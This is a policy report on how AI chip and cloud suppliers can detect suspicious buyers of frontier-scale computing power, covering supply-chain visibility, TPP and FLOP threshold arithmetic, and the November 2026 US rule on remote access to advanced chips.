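# Detecting suspicious acquisition of frontier-scale computing power through supplier monitoring

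## Who sells AI computing power and what each seller can see

Supplier monitoring means using the companies that make, sell and rent out AI hardware to spot customers who should not have it or who hide what it is for, much as banks look for money launderers among their account holders. The method suits AI because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and anyone who wants that much computing power ("compute") has to buy or rent it from a supplier. The order, delivery address and payment usually exist well before the model is finished.

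*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. A cluster of thousands of chips uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips, but people can easily copy data and algorithms. Anyone can count chips and add up their speed, and a few firms control the hardest steps of production. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. More firms are involved in selling the chips once they leave the factory, and what each seller can see depends on its place in the supply chain.

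### One chip, from designer to tenant

Nvidia is the largest designer of advanced AI chips (those fast enough to fall under US export controls), and AMD is its main rival. Both send their designs to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. The foundry knows its customer, the design and the number of wafers it has processed, but little about what happens next. TSMC warned investors in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about downstream users. It therefore cannot fully prevent diversion, the movement of goods to a user, place or use other than the declared one. The warning came months after TSMC's AI silicon had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

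The designer then sells the chip. In its filing with US securities regulators for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Direct customers include cloud companies and AI developers that run the chips themselves, as well as server builders, distributors and system integrators that pass them on. One direct customer accounted for 16% of that quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue, so Nvidia presumably knows its direct customers very well.

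Nvidia reports revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer and cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server builders are based, accounted for $27.0 billion, or 28% of the total. In its *Segment Information* for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of data centre revenue from these customers traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia therefore has some information about its end customers, but the figure is an estimate and doesn't show where the end customers for the remaining quarter or so of that revenue are.

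Nvidia learns more about projects it backs financially. It has guaranteed data centre leases for some AI cloud companies, and in August 2026 it agreed to back leases for an OpenAI affiliate covering about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load at a campus in Ohio. A guarantor on that scale learns the site, the tenant and the construction schedule.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps the sales channels. Some end customers buy from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. A server builder knows the exact configuration of each machine. It also knows the site when it delivers straight to a data centre, but when it ships to a distributor it may know only the warehouse address. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers and instead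 supply a diffuse worldwide network of smaller resellers.

The reseller is often the only hardware seller to meet the end user, who will operate the machines. Its checks are called know your customer (KYC), a term from banking, and are meant to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. In practice, Avellar and Grunewald report, exporters mostly collect a business name, an address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with a local business registry. For high-risk cases they would add the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

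A reseller can also ask about the intended use, but it has only the buyer's word for the answer. The paperwork cannot show whether the buyer will install the servers or resell them. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, allegations of diverted or missing chips totaled the equivalent of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of comparison) by the end of 2025.

After a chip is installed, a compute provider, or cloud company, may rent out its processing time over a network. The provider holds fuller records than any seller earlier in the supply chain. They show which chips each tenant had, for how long, and who paid, and in some cases how heavily the chips were used and how much power they drew. These records can establish how much computing a tenant did, but they are much weaker evidence of what the computing was for.

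Renting can also make accurate hardware records misleading. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* summarises a case in which 32 server racks went to an Indonesian telecoms company. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup working on AI for finance and health, rented the racks' computing power from that company, although the headline says the chips themselves went to China. A hardware seller could have correctly recorded an Indonesian buyer and delivery site and still have missed the user. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate such rentals, according to Avellar and Grunewald. However, a licence condition in the Federal Register of January 2026 required certain companies receiving chips to run KYC checks on their remote users.

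The table shows what a seller can ordinarily see at each step. A seller can learn more by asking, but a dishonest customer can hide information.

| Seller | Buyer it can name | Quantity it sees | Delivery and payment | What it learns about use | What it does not normally learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The chip designer | All wafers of a design | Ships to a packaging or test plant; the designer pays | The type of chip, from the design | Who buys the finished chip |
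| Designer | Direct customers and some large indirect ones | Total sales of its chips | Ships where the direct customer asks; that customer pays | A broad market category | Many end users and most cloud tenants |
| Server builder | Data centres that order directly; otherwise a distributor or reseller | Its own output, machine by machine | A data centre or a warehouse; the direct buyer pays | Hints from the configuration | Resale after delivery |
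| Distributor | Resellers | All orders passing through it | Usually a reseller's address; the reseller pays | Little | The end user, unless the reseller names one |
| Reseller | The declared end user | One customer's order with that reseller | The customer's stated site and bank | The customer's declaration | Orders placed elsewhere, hidden owners, later resale |
| Compute provider | The tenant | Chip-hours rented from that provider | Its own data centre; the tenant's account | Usage records and a declared purpose | Capacity rented elsewhere, and anyone behind the tenant |

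### Volume at the top, names at the bottom

Suppose a buyer wants 4,000 chips in 500 eight-chip servers. It sets up ten companies in five countries, and each orders 50 servers from a different reseller. Each reseller sees a customer with a registered name and a plausible address ordering 400 chips. The distributors see orders from resellers. The server builder sees 500 servers shipped in several batches among many thousands of others, and Nvidia sees another quarter of strong demand from a server builder. No single seller knows both that the ten companies have one owner and that their orders total 4,000 chips.

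Structuring means splitting a purchase so that each part stays under a reporting threshold. It also works for rented capacity. Avellar and Grunewald expect evasive tenants to spread work across several cloud providers, and suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

Less than half of the market is this opaque, on Nvidia's figures, but the share is growing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers, the giant cloud and internet companies. The owners of those chips are known, though some of the customers renting them are not. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to this group nearly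 tripled in a year while hyperscale sales grew 71%, which lifted the group's share of data centre revenue from roughly 31% to 44%. Many of these buyers are well known, but an unfamiliar buyer is much more likely to be in this group than among the hyperscalers.

The law gives chip and server makers only a limited reason to check where their products end up. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, also requires a seller who encounters a red flag, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, to inquire before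 going ahead. It also forbids sellers to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

These duties demand the most from a seller who already has some information about the user. A designer two sales away may never receive the name that would have raised suspicion. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says that enforcement gaps remain among resellers and distributors, even though recent BIS guidance lists red flags for them, and calls for stronger verification of these intermediaries. That focus seems right because they hold the names, but they are probably also the hardest sellers to verify, since resellers are numerous, often small and scattered across many jurisdictions.

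### What makes a buyer suspicious

The information a seller needs depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Most monitoring so far serves US export controls, which aim to keep chips from barred buyers, so the buyer's identity is nearly all that matters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Selling an advanced chip to such a subsidiary requires a licence wherever the subsidiary operates, so its beneficial owner matters more than its address.

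The size of a purchase hardly matters for export controls. C4ADS's list of Chinese university purchases includes a contract that Minzu University of China awarded for a facial recognition server. That purchase is too small for training a leading AI model, but an exporter should still stop the sale if the server contains a controlled chip.

A government might instead want to find developers who avoid safety rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one scheme under discussion, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider verifies the notice before granting access to large-scale compute. The Minzu server would be far too small to matter under such a scheme. The suspicious customer could be a domestic company with public accounts and respectable owners that would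 pass an export check but tries to rent 20,000 chips for three months without having filed a notice.

Monitoring could also help verify an international limit on AI development, which even a known buyer with a declared purpose may violate. Koopmanschap and Barten propose testing whether every new chip covered by the agreement ends up in a monitored facility. If a state laboratory openly bought 10,000 chips but inspectors logged only 9,400 at its declared site, the 600 missing chips would be the only warning sign, since neither the laboratory's identity nor its stated purpose would have raised suspicion.

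Sales records would give inspectors an incomplete start on that accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI's separate search for large data centres found facilities housing only 15% of the total. The supplier may also be based in the country under inspection, a problem that export controls mostly avoid, so the other parties would have reason to check the supplier as well as the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald still see export enforcement as a useful trial of methods that a future agreement could adopt.

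Whatever the purpose, suppliers handle a new order in much the same way. The supplier first converts the order into an amount of compute, because two orders for the same number of chips can differ several-fold in speed. It finds out which rules apply to that amount and destination. Then it checks who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do, and whether the size and timing of the order make sense for such a customer. After the sale, a hardware seller checks that the machines arrived and stayed where they should, while a compute provider monitors what its tenant uses. If a red flag comes up at any point, the supplier has to resolve it, refuse the business or report it.

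## Turning an order into an amount of computing power

An order lists chips, servers or racks, but laws and treaty proposals set their limits in terms of speed, total computation or electric power. To compare an order with these limits, a supplier needs to calculate the combined speed of the hardware and the amount of computation a customer could do with it. The supplier can calculate the speed from the order alone, but to estimate the total computation it also has to assume how long and how efficiently the customer will run the chips.

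### The speed of an order

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The rate is doubled to count the multiplication and the addition in each step as separate operations. Nvidia's H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

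The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026 to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed this threshold. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. Nvidia also sells the B200 in a rack of 72, the GB200 NVL72, with a TPP of 2,592,000. It takes five of these racks to exceed the threshold, since four come to about 10.4 million and five to almost 13 million.

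Counting chips without accounting for their performance can therefore mislead a supplier. The buyer in the previous section split an order for 4,000 chips among ten front companies, so each company ordered 400. That many H100s add up to 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but the same number of B200s add up to 14.4 million, which exceeds it.

TPP uses a chip's speed when it processes every number in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. A seller who puts that figure in the formula will calculate double the order's actual computing power.

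Confusion over units can cause a much larger error. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72", the name of a design that links 72 chips. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* took this to mean about 100,000 systems, although OpenAI had spoken of more than 100,000 individual chips. If each system were a 72-chip rack, the total would be 7.2 million chips. A supplier should establish whether "unit" on an order means a chip, a server or a rack before doing any arithmetic.

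### The work an order could do

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A supplier can estimate it from hardware:

**total FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

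If a customer trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, each H100 performs 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 operations, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 32,500 H100s. The 758 H100s that exceed the US threshold would perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same period and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

A B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so under the same assumptions it would perform about 7.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. About 14,300 of them, or 199 full racks, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

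The TPP values and the unit counts for the threshold in this table are the National Law Review's approximations; BIS does not convert its threshold into a number of chips. The last column comes from applying the formula above to each chip's 16-bit speed.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Units needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
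| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 32,500 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 24,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 14,300 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 | 199 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 14,300 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 | 199 |

The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, but the B300 is no better in the last column. Its advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its TPP because TPP is the highest value a chip reaches at any bit length. A customer training with 16-bit numbers gains nothing from faster 4-bit arithmetic, so TPP can overstate how much faster a new chip will train a model.

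The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their cost estimates on B200s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. On that basis, about 5,700 B200s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, well under half the number in the table. Doubling the length of the run would halve the number needed. A hardware seller can only guess at the precision, utilisation and run length, but a compute provider's usage records should allow a much better estimate.

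Developers can use a second method, which starts from the size of the model and which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls parameter-based. Suppliers rarely have the details it needs. An inspector who obtained estimates from both methods could compare them, and a large gap would suggest that the developer had misreported the model or had also used the chips for something else.

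### Chips, megawatts and money

Some limits concern electric power, and a supplier may learn a site's power supply before it learns how many chips are going in. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts a GB200 rack at about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Its 50% allowance for cooling and other site systems raises the figure to 2.9 kilowatts per chip. The five racks that exceed 12,000,000 TPP would draw about 0.7 megawatts, or 1 megawatt with the allowance, and the 199 racks in the table would draw 28 megawatts, or 42 with it.

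Power is a looser measure than a chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 6,400 H100-equivalents. The conversion is still precise enough to distinguish a 1-megawatt customer from a 50-megawatt one. It can also be used to catch gross errors. For example, 100,000 GB200 racks would need 14 gigawatts before cooling, more than ten times the power of the New Carlisle campus.

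A rental budget gives another rough check. Infobae's cost estimate for Astra assumes $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. At those prices, renting 334 B200s for 90 days would cost about $2 million, and renting enough of them to perform 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $80 million to $110 million. Many startups could afford the first sum, so a customer's ability to pay is little help in judging whether an order of that size is suspicious.

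### The size of frontier training in late 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra probably took more. Infobae reports that OpenAI used 100,000 chips to train it at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. If the chips performed like B200s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the total was between 7 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, which include faster 8-bit arithmetic, it could have been as high as 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Infobae gives no source for the duration, so only the order of magnitude is reasonably certain.

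A frontier-scale run at the end of 2026 is thus about 10²⁷ FLOP. A customer would need about 143,000 B200s to do that much in 90 days on the first set of assumptions, and about 57,000 on the second. Huang expects the next step to be 400,000 chips, and Infobae estimates they would need about 1.2 gigawatts. They would do 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation.

An order can exceed the US threshold of 12,000,000 TPP and still be tiny by frontier standards. It takes 334 B200s to exceed the threshold, and Astra's cluster had about 300 times that many chips.

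### Why the thresholds differ so much

The table converts the main thresholds into numbers of H100s, assuming a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. After conversion, the highest threshold is about 2,000 times the lowest.

| Threshold | Purpose | H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Largest group of chips that one proposed treaty would allow outside monitored facilities | 16 | 4.9 × 10²² |
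| 12,000,000 TPP | Limits the computing power that foreign data centres can give Chinese and other restricted companies before their chip suppliers need a US licence | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Marks models that the EU presumes to be among the most capable, whose developers must notify the Commission and assess risks | 3,250 | 10²⁵ |
| 10 megawatts | Identifies data centres that BIS advises exporters to examine more closely | about 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
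| 10²⁶ FLOP | Marks models whose developers have disclosure duties under California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 32,500 | 10²⁶ |

Part of the spread arises because the thresholds apply to different things. The two FLOP thresholds apply to a finished model, regardless of how fast the developer trained it. A company that kept 758 H100s busy for a little over a year would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The megawatt figure applies to a building. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends extra scrutiny of a site this size because it may be able to offer many chips to customers from countries of concern. Rough conversions do little harm here because exceeding the megawatt figure prompts a closer look and doesn't prohibit anything.

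The rest of the spread comes from how much each regulator or author wants to catch. The EU is trying to pick out only the leading models. A treaty to stop dangerous training has to catch every serious violation, including one that a developer has split among hidden sites. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days but take five years to reach 10²⁴. About twenty such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in 90 days, so even a limit equivalent to 16 H100s leaves only a moderate margin. A single server with eight B200s would exceed that limit.

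Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far more harmful than one that is too low. Other treaty authors disagree about what the limit should be. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of four proposals, the level at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four also require licenses for fast clusters, starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) in one and 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) in the other. Better measurement by suppliers can't settle the disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is at a given scale.

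### How a fixed threshold ages

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed threshold set at the frontier would equal a fifth of the frontier level after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. On the 16-bit assumptions above, Astra's 100,000 chips would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 31 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days.

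The number of models above a fixed threshold grows accordingly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, although its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80. The threshold will soon include many ordinary commercial projects, and suppliers that treat all of them as exceptional will have little time for the suspicious ones.

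Better chips also make a fixed TPP threshold cheaper to reach. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which implies about $24 million for the 758 that exceed 12,000,000 TPP. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an Epoch AI finding that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, the same TPP will cost about $11 million in 2027. With a fixed power threshold, the amount of computing allowed rises as chips improve. Heffernan also cites an estimate that energy efficiency improves by about 34% a year, so 10 megawatts supports more computing every year. This partly keeps the threshold up to date, but frontier training is growing much faster.

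By contrast, better training methods gradually make a fixed limit too lax, because they let developers use less computing to reach the capability it was meant to prevent. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not assessed as markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite being pretrained on more data than any model before it. Erben and colleagues add that the link between initial training and capability has weakened as developers use more computing to generate synthetic data and to let models reason at length before they answer. FLOP measures a project's size much better than its danger, but it is still useful to suppliers because they can estimate it before the model exists.

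Regulators can revise the number periodically. The EU's AI Act already provides for updates, and Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews, with the threshold aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch AI's median projection, even 10²⁶ FLOP would soon be too low to single out so few models. Regulators can take new training methods into account in a review, which no simple formula does, but they have to act in time. Revisions also don't always follow the growth of the technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced and has now rescinded, allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s. The new figure of 12,000,000 TPP is less than half that, and it limits access through data centres instead of yearly purchases. A supplier therefore has to check both the size of a revised limit and what it covers.

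A regulator could also set the threshold as a fixed share of the computing power that chipmakers add each year, so that it rises automatically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a threshold of 12 million TPP would rise to 30 million after one year and 75 million after two. Frontier training would grow 25-fold in those two years if its trend held, so the threshold would still fall behind, though more slowly than a fixed one. The regulator would also need reliable production figures from every major chipmaker, including those outside its reach.

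Tying the threshold to the largest training run would follow the frontier more closely. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 235 notable models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 11 were trained with more than a tenth as much computing power as the largest run. However, developers often keep the size of their runs secret. Epoch AI has had to infer some models' training compute from benchmark scores, and such estimates are too uncertain to base a legal duty on.

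Periodic revision seems the best of these options for finding leading developers, provided that the regulator publishes a table of chip equivalents with each new figure. A sales team needs a definite number on the day an order arrives. An automatic increase could apply if a review is late.

Export controls are a harder case for indexing. If the US threshold rose with production, restricted companies could rent over six times as much computing power after two years, and better training methods would make each unit more useful. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep those companies a fixed distance behind the market, but not if the aim is to deny them a particular capability.

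Scher and colleagues want to stop capabilities from advancing at all, which would require a treaty limit to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that hidden sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At around 1,000, a data centre can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, so satellite images are little help. As the limit falls, inspectors will depend more on sellers' records of where the chips went.

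## What the law requires of suppliers

The most detailed legal duties to watch who uses AI chips come from a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. US law already required a licence to sell an advanced AI chip to a restricted-country company. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Most of the industry believed such a company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre abroad. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the licence requirement to hardware for data centres that rent a lot of computing power to these companies, so sellers have to find out about their customers' customers.

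### Which sales need a licence

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips or servers will go to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (758 H100s) to restricted-country companies. The threshold applies to the computing power those companies can use, whatever the size of the shipment. Suppose a Japanese data centre with 5,000 B200s rents 350 of them, or 12.6 million TPP, to Chinese companies. As the rule is worded, a supplier would need a licence to send that data centre even one more server, regardless of who would use it. If the Chinese companies rented 300 B200s, or 10.8 million TPP, this part of the rule would not apply.

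Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Large cloud companies often run their data centres this way, so many will have to count capacity across a whole region or more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that they consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether an operator must combine the capacity of unrelated customers. Three Chinese tenants with 5 million TPP each would exceed the threshold together but not separately, so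 a cautious operator will add them up.

The control also covers computing power that benefits a restricted-country company indirectly. In the BIS examples quoted by Holland & Knight, a tenant from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides the company with models. The last example could be very broad, since a developer in London might train one model and sell access to it in many countries, including China. A data centre operator would need to know about those sales, and its existing contracts may give it no right to ask.

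The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the hardware (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Foreign data centres run by US companies get no exemption. A reseller or operator that knows of the prohibited use also can't rely on the exemption that US export rules often give foreign products with little US content.

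The one exception is for a "commercial recommender system", software that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, like that used by online shops and social media companies. A system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. Anyone who relies on the exception must report to BIS the name of the restricted-country company, the aggregate TPP and the checks they made, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The exception will probably be hard to police, because a tenant could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within weeks.

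Exceeding the threshold doesn't amount to a ban, because BIS reviews each licence application on its merits.

### What a seller has to find out and pass on

To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving it, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

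This presumption gives a supplier a reason to find out who a data centre's tenants are, because not knowing now counts against the supplier. Previously, a server builder could sell to a data centre that kept its tenants confidential and truthfully say that it did not know who they were. However, the supplier still sees only the data centre's account of its tenants. A data centre that lies, or that has been deceived by a front company, can provide paperwork that looks complete.

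Suppliers should also ask about ownership that would not trigger the licence requirement. The trigger depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean startup with a Chinese minority investor might not count towards the threshold, but the data centre should still identify the investor. Lawyers differ on how far control matters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger as covering companies that restricted-country persons own or control, and Holland & Knight thinks that BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control. Until BIS clarifies the point, it is safer for a supplier to treat a controlling stake as enough to trigger the requirement.

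When a supplier makes a sale without a licence, it must notify the recipient that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance and will need a licence if it later provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted-country companies. The supplier must also keep a record of the notice. An operator that has received one will find it hard to plead ignorance later. BIS can also write to a company to impose a licence requirement on particular items, customers or destinations, which lets the government act on intelligence that the supplier could not have gathered itself.

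Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that an operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12,000,000 threshold. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of new chips.

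### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) attributes the choice of countries to concern that companies there were passing chips on to China and other restricted destinations. When judging an application, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Department can add countries. Holland & Knight also lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, though BIS's summary of the rule does not mention one.

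Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country-based licence requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report is due on the first business day of the following month. It must state the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. Other licence requirements still apply. For example, a US cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Chinese companies.

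The monthly reports and licence applications should let BIS see nearly all lawful sales of these chips to the five countries. If a buyer split an order among ten front companies, BIS would hold all ten applications and could look for a common owner, but it would need staff and software to find one.

An Indonesian telecoms company rented 32 racks to INF Tech of Shanghai. If each rack held 72 B200s, the total was about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. The rules have since changed, and the supplier would now need a licence because the racks were going to Indonesia. A second ground would apply if the supplier knew, or the law presumed it knew, about the tenant.

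### Earlier attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and from anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. These requirements applied to US companies whether or not they had ties to China, but suppliers did not have to report.

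The order also led to a proposed rule for cloud companies in January 2024. It would have required US providers of rented computing power, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity and beneficial owners of foreign customers and to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, which the revocation left in place, so Commerce could in principle have continued with them. The November 2026 rule does not revive the identity checks or the reporting requirement.

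The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It divided the world into tiers and required licences for most large exports. Smaller orders didn't need a licence, but a supplier had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, according to JD Supra, and a buyer had to tell BIS when it reached its yearly limit. That shipment threshold is about 200 H100s, so BIS would have received early warning of quite modest purchases. After protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the rule, including the advance notice requirement.

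The Trump administration has loosened some controls as well as tightening others. A January 2026 rule allowed licensed sales of H200-class chips to China, but capped total shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. BIS's May 2026 guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in restricted countries still stands, and the November rule applies the same headquarters test to tenants.

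### Objections to the November rule

The first dispute is over BIS's legal authority. In 2009 BIS advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill that would let it control remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

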